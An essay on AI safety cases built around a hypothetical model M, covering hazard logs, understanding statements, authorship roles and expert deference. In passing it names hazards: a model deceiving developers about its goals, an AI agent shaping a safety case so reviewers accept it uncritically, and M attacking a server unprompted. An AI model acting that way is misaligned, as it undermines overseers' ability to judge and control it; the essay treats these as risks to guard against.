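The comparison with aircraft helps only up to a point, because engineers design an engine part by part and can explain why each part has its shape, whereas nobody designs a model's abilities this way. A reader would therefore learn less about M from a record of its training than about an engine from its design records, so the safety case has to rely more on tests. But the training record could still show whether the developer tried to keep dangerous material out of the training data, or noticed a warning sign and carried on.

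Feakins and colleagues also find that the AI literature chooses its hazards inconsistently. Some authors consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. This makes it unclear when a known problem, such as training a model towards the wrong goal, begins to count as a hazard, and who decides. In older industries, engineers identify the hazards first, reduce the risk from each as far as is reasonable, and record the remaining risk. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept it.

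One recommendation is to keep a hazard log, which records each hazard and can be linked to a system that assigns someone to deal with it. But a log helps only if open entries can stop a decision. In the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, hazard H73 was on the list for years, and the people who signed off the case did so with entries still open.

Their example is a GSN argument that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events, a model deceiving its developers about its goals and a model helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The case for each rests on controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, which include the stages that other AI cases neglect. However, the top goal is close to the plain assertion of safety that McDermid and Kelly advised against, and a complete case would need to cover many more hazards.

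Feakins and colleagues object to writing a separate safety case for each stage of a model's life, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The same objection could apply to dividing a case between teams. If M's developer had kept a single hazard log from the start, someone would have had to add an entry when the developer decided to give the product a browser and the ability to run code. The capability and safeguards teams would then have known, before choosing their tests, that one of them had to find out what M could do with those tools.

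## Who has to understand the whole argument?

A hazard log can show M's teams what to test, but somebody still has to combine their results and decide on the release. The justification for that decision could be in one person's mind, in a document, or in an institution with procedures for answering challenges.

One person has the justification if she can reconstruct every step and defend it without help. Hardly anyone could do this for M, because it would take expert knowledge of hacking, AI safeguards, criminals and monitoring. People also overestimate how well they understand a complex system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step, according to research on the "illusion of explanatory depth" cited in *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026). And if only one person has the justification, the developer loses it when she leaves.

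A document contains the justification if it passes the recovery test. The document remains when people leave, and outsiders can check it. But it may contain a sound argument that nobody at the developer understands, so nobody notices when a new fact undermines it. Bloomfield calls this kind of gap in understanding epistemic debt. The term comes from research on programmers who use AI assistants and end up with working code they don't understand well enough to correct. An AI agent inside the company might also shape the safety case so that reviewers accept it without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues treat this as a separate risk in their 2026 paper on understanding.

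No individual has to understand the whole argument. An institution has the justification if it gets every challenge to someone who can answer it and withdraws the claim when nobody can. The danger is that nobody is responsible for the connections between the parts, as with the Nimrod safety case. The procedures may also be too slow, since M's developer might first learn of an objection through a cyber attack.

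M's developer needs the document in any case, because people inside and outside the company need something to check. It is harder to say how much any one person must understand.

### Elgin on understanding

Bloomfield's answer draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argued in her 2017 book *True Enough* that the theory of knowledge should focus more on understanding. In *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin defines understanding a topic as reflectively endorsing a connected network of commitments that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence, and lets a person reason about the topic and perhaps act on it. These commitments include methods and standards of evidence as well as beliefs.

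Grasping a topic is partly a skill. Colombo's review of Elgin's book *True Enough* quotes her description of grasping a topic as knowing how to make some inferences and avoid others. By this standard, an executive who can recite the four findings about M does not understand the safety case unless she can also use them, for example to work out whether a bank may connect M to its payment system.

Elgin thinks that some falsehoods help people understand. She calls an inaccurate representation a "felicitous falsehood" if it still serves its purpose, often because it leaves out distracting detail, as when a physicist imagines a surface without friction. The threat modellers' novice with less than $30,000 is a similar simplification, which is harmless if the people it leaves out don't affect the decision, but experienced criminals probably do. Some philosophers reply to Elgin that a false model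 is valuable only because it leads people to true conclusions. That seems right for a safety case, where the threat modellers may simplify the attackers, but their conclusion about the risk is useful only if it is true.

A person's commitments are in reflective equilibrium when each is reasonable in light of the others and of what she believed before. In an interview with Tanner, in *Understanding in Science and Elsewhere*, Elgin gives the example of people who think asparagus is rich in vitamin C and also that only tropical fruits contain it. They have to give up or amend one of these beliefs, then check how the change affects the rest. She adds that "pure coherence is too easy", because Trollope's novel *Barchester Towers* is more coherent than almost any scientific theory. An account also needs a tether to the facts, so that it could fail a test. Evidence can provide this tether, as a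 fabric sample in a catalogue shows a colour by having it. M's 100 attack tasks are a good sample of real attacks only if they share the features that make real attacks hard.

Bloomfield warns that people who have reached equilibrium are reluctant to accept anything new, because they have already made everything fit. He cites Hannah Arendt, who wrote that people's first impulse after an unprecedented event is to force it into familiar categories. For example, if M attacked a server that no user had asked it to attack, the teams might record this as a failed safeguard, because their safety case covers only misuse by people.

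In Elgin's theory, a commitment is acceptable if the members of an ideal community of free and equal inquirers would endorse it on reflection. Colombo thinks Elgin could have paid closer attention to the institutions that constrain real inquirers. This limitation matters here because M's teams work for a company that wants to sell M.

### The Personal Understanding Statement

Bloomfield proposed two documents to make understanding open to inspection. An Understanding Basis sets out why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. In a Personal Understanding Statement, somebody who relies on that document explains what she herself understands. Barrett and colleagues worked out the details with Bloomfield, and structured the statement as a small safety case in the style of Assurance 2.0. Its top claim is that her understanding is sufficient for the decision. This claim covers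 four objects of understanding:

- **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence.
- **The system in context:** the system and the environment in which it will operate.
- **The decision in its frame:** what the decision is for, and what follows if it is wrong.
- **The choice of frame:** why this is the decision to make, and not some alternative.

Someone could fully understand the first three and still answer the wrong question. For example, M's integrator might know why the developer wants to release M with a browser and code execution, but not have asked whether the developer could first release M without them.

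For each object, the person has to show five capabilities. The table applies them to M's safety justification.

| Capability | What the integrator might have to do |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the top claim follows from the four findings |
| Explain | Put the argument in her own words for a hospital manager whose systems an attacker might target |
| Predict | Say what would happen to the case if the developer stopped suspending accounts |
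| Challenge | Find errors that a colleague has planted in the argument |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change for version 10, and whether the teams could manage it |

For each part of the statement, the person also has to say whether she has direct grasp of it, meaning she can defend it herself, or relies on warranted deference to the people who produced it. If she defers, she must know what the part is for and give her grounds for trusting them, so that a reader can see where her own understanding ends and question those grounds.

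The statement also includes a register of what she does not understand. Each entry records how well she understands the item (not at all, its role only, partially or fully) and whether her decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, the gap is harmless. For example, an executive can approve a release without knowing how a test works, as long as she needs only its result. If the decision does depend on understanding the item, she must fill the gap, defer to someone on stated grounds, or refuse to decide.

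Barrett and colleagues suggest three possible verdicts: sufficient, sufficient subject to reservations, and insufficient. A doubtful verdict can send the safety case back to the experts for revision. These verdicts are a clear improvement on a signature, which shows that somebody approved the case but not how much of it they understood.

### The trial at RobotCorp

The team tried the method on its safety case for RobotCorp's coding agent. Each of four members took one object of understanding and devised ways to test a decision-maker's grasp of it. For example, she might have to:

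- rebuild the ways in which the agent could cause harm, with the safety case closed
- describe the system and its risks on one page for a production-line worker
- predict the effects of six changes that an expert keeps secret until the test, and get at least five right or give good reasons for her answers
- imagine that she is a saboteur inside RobotCorp, and describe how she would bring about a bad decision

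Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody took these tests. The trial therefore shows that people can write such tests, but not that the tests can distinguish a decision-maker who understands the case from one who only talks well about it. In their summary of results, Barrett and colleagues report tests for all five capabilities on all four objects, but the test of revision for the safety justification is blank. They also left some people to mark their own answers, which would be a weak check on anyone who is overconfident.

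More encouragingly, writing the statements showed team members what they did not understand about a safety case they had built themselves. The entry on the decision records no understanding at all of where the target of a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm came from. Deferring to someone else could not have helped, because nobody had derived the number, according to the team's own list of defeaters.

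The member who took the safety justification listed three gaps: how well the oversight controls perform, how quickly RobotCorp would detect a problem or respond to an update, and a weakness in the argument about the agent's situational awareness. The decision depended on all three, but the register left them unresolved. The statement still claimed enough understanding to continue investing. This may be reasonable for a decision to fund more work, which RobotCorp could reverse. But it also shows how easily someone can fill in the register properly and still reach the conclusion she wanted.

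### Four roles in place of the author

A Personal Understanding Statement covers one person, so it does not settle who should do what in a group. Habgood-Coote faced that question for scientific papers, and argued that authorship combines duties that often belong to different people. A technician may deserve credit for collecting the data but disagree with the conclusion, and a senior scientist may be able to defend the paper without having done much of the work. The proposal replaces authors with four roles:

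- **Contributors** put work into the project.
- **Writers** put the paper together, and are responsible for its consistency and for asserting only what they believe and know.
- **Spokespersons** coordinate replies to criticism after publication and any decision to retract.
- **Guarantors** give their word that all the claims in the paper are true.

The same person can have several roles. Habgood-Coote's own paper lists about 40 contributors and names Habgood-Coote alone in the other three roles.

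For M, the four evaluation teams and any outside testers are contributors, each answering for its own finding, and the integrator is the writer. Habgood-Coote points out that a group can give a duty to all its members, divide it between them, give it to one person or hold it collectively. M's teams can divide the duty to know the evidence, because each team knows its own. The duty to keep the whole case consistent has to belong to the integrator, because a team that checks only its own part won't notice that another team means something different by "novice".

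The spokesperson should probably be whoever runs M after release, because new evidence will mostly arrive then. This person also needs the power to take M offline, since a retraction on paper would not stop an attacker from using M.

The guarantor is the hardest role to fill. The executive who approves the release has the authority but may not understand the argument, while the integrator understands more of it but may be unable to stop the release. In the shorter account that BSPS published, the guarantor vouches for the headline claim and stakes their credibility on the whole paper. An executive could do this for M if she wrote her own statement, understood the decision herself, and was warranted in deferring to the integrator on much of the argument.

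Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla argued that the work in some research is so divided that no one person can be its writer or guarantor. Habgood-Coote agrees, but adds that every participant can still be a contributor, and offers three options. The role of writer or guarantor can stay empty, the researchers can do more work until one of them can fill it, or a collective body can fill it.

The first option suits a physics paper, whose readers would at least learn that nobody vouches for the whole. A safety case that names no guarantor should not justify releasing M. A collective guarantor, such as a committee of the integrator and the four team leaders, could work if the members examined the connections together and had the power to stop the release. Without that, the committee would repeat the Nimrod arrangement. More work is the best option for M, and a Personal Understanding Statement would help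 the developer see what work is missing.

### A statement for M's integrator

Suppose that the capability team has repeated its tests on version 9, still without tools, and M has solved 22 of the 100 attack tasks. The threat modellers have confirmed that they would call the added risk small for any score up to 25. The developer now wants to release version 9 to the public with a browser and the ability to run code. The integrator's register might include these entries:

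| Part of the case | What the integrator grasps | Does the decision depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the four findings combine | Direct grasp. She can explain that the top claim needs all four, because the limit of 20 attempts per attacker works only if the monitoring team suspends accounts. | Yes | She relies on her own understanding |
| How the capability team scored M's attack code | Its role only. She cannot tell whether attack code works. An outside laboratory marked the same 100 answers without seeing the team's marks, and counted 23 successes. | Yes | She defers to the team, and the outside check is her ground for doing so |
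| What M can do with the product's tools | Partial. She has read in the appendix that M took over a poorly defended server, but no team has measured how often it succeeds or against which defences. | Yes | She does not approve the release |

The second entry is warranted deference because she knows what the score is for and could say what would follow if the true figure were above 25. She should also record that the laboratory checked only the marking. If the tasks were badly chosen, both sets of marks would be misleading.

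She has nobody to defer to on the third entry. The capability team knows that M can take over one kind of server, but it has not studied the question the decision depends on. The verdict is therefore "insufficient", however well she understands the rest. The developer can pay for the missing tests, or reconsider the frame and release M without the tools. The gap would then no longer matter, but the safeguards team would have to confirm that its result also holds for the simpler product.

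### Where the deference ends

One could object that deference only moves the problem, since the executive trusts the integrator, who trusts the head of the capability team, who trusts the engineer who wrote the scoring program. Barrett and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves, using the example of a chief executive who defers to a chief technology officer, who defers to a head of research, who defers to the safety engineers. They leave open what would justify such a chain.

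Part of the answer is to find out where the chain ends, because, as Hardwig argued, somebody in it must have the evidence. If everyone in the chain wrote a short statement, a reader could trace the deference to a person with direct grasp, or find that there is no such person, as with RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000 figure. The statements could also reveal a circle, such as M's capability team and safeguards team each testing less because it trusted the other.

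Relying on experts can also be the most reasonable choice. Elgin told Tanner that ordinary people should defer to physicists about mass, because their own ideas are mostly out of date and physicists, though fewer, have much better reasons. Her book *Epistemic Ecology* (2025) gives a more general account of how people correct their mistakes, individually and together. According to New Books Network, she argues that individuals correct themselves using shared standards that they also contribute to, so thinking for oneself and depending on others support each other. M's integrator would do both if she questioned the capability team's marking, had an outside laboratory check it, and then relied on the result.

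But physics is an easy case, because physicists have published their reasons and other people have tested them for centuries. The eight specialists who judged M's added risk left no record of their discussion, and their job titles would be poor grounds for deferring to them. The integrator would do better to ask how their earlier forecasts turned out. If they have made none, she could ask each specialist separately how their judgement would change if the safeguards stopped 80 per cent of misuse instead of 95, and see whether the answers make sense.

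Even if a chain ends with a real expert, it leaves out the connections between the parts, so somebody has to understand those directly. That person needs to know what each finding claims, the conditions under which it holds, and what happens to the top claim if the finding fails. This is far less than understanding every test, and one careful person could probably do it for M's four findings. A case with hundreds of findings might need several integrators, and then somebody would have to understand how the integrators' parts fit together.

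Deference also has a limit that no procedure can remove. Barrett and colleagues considered how their method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI with current techniques would cause human extinction. People usually justify deference by pointing to proven competence, but nobody has proven competence with a kind of system that does not yet exist. A later version of M might similarly have abilities that none of the developer's teams knows how to test. The integrator could then have good reason to trust all her colleagues and still have nobody to defer to on the most important question.
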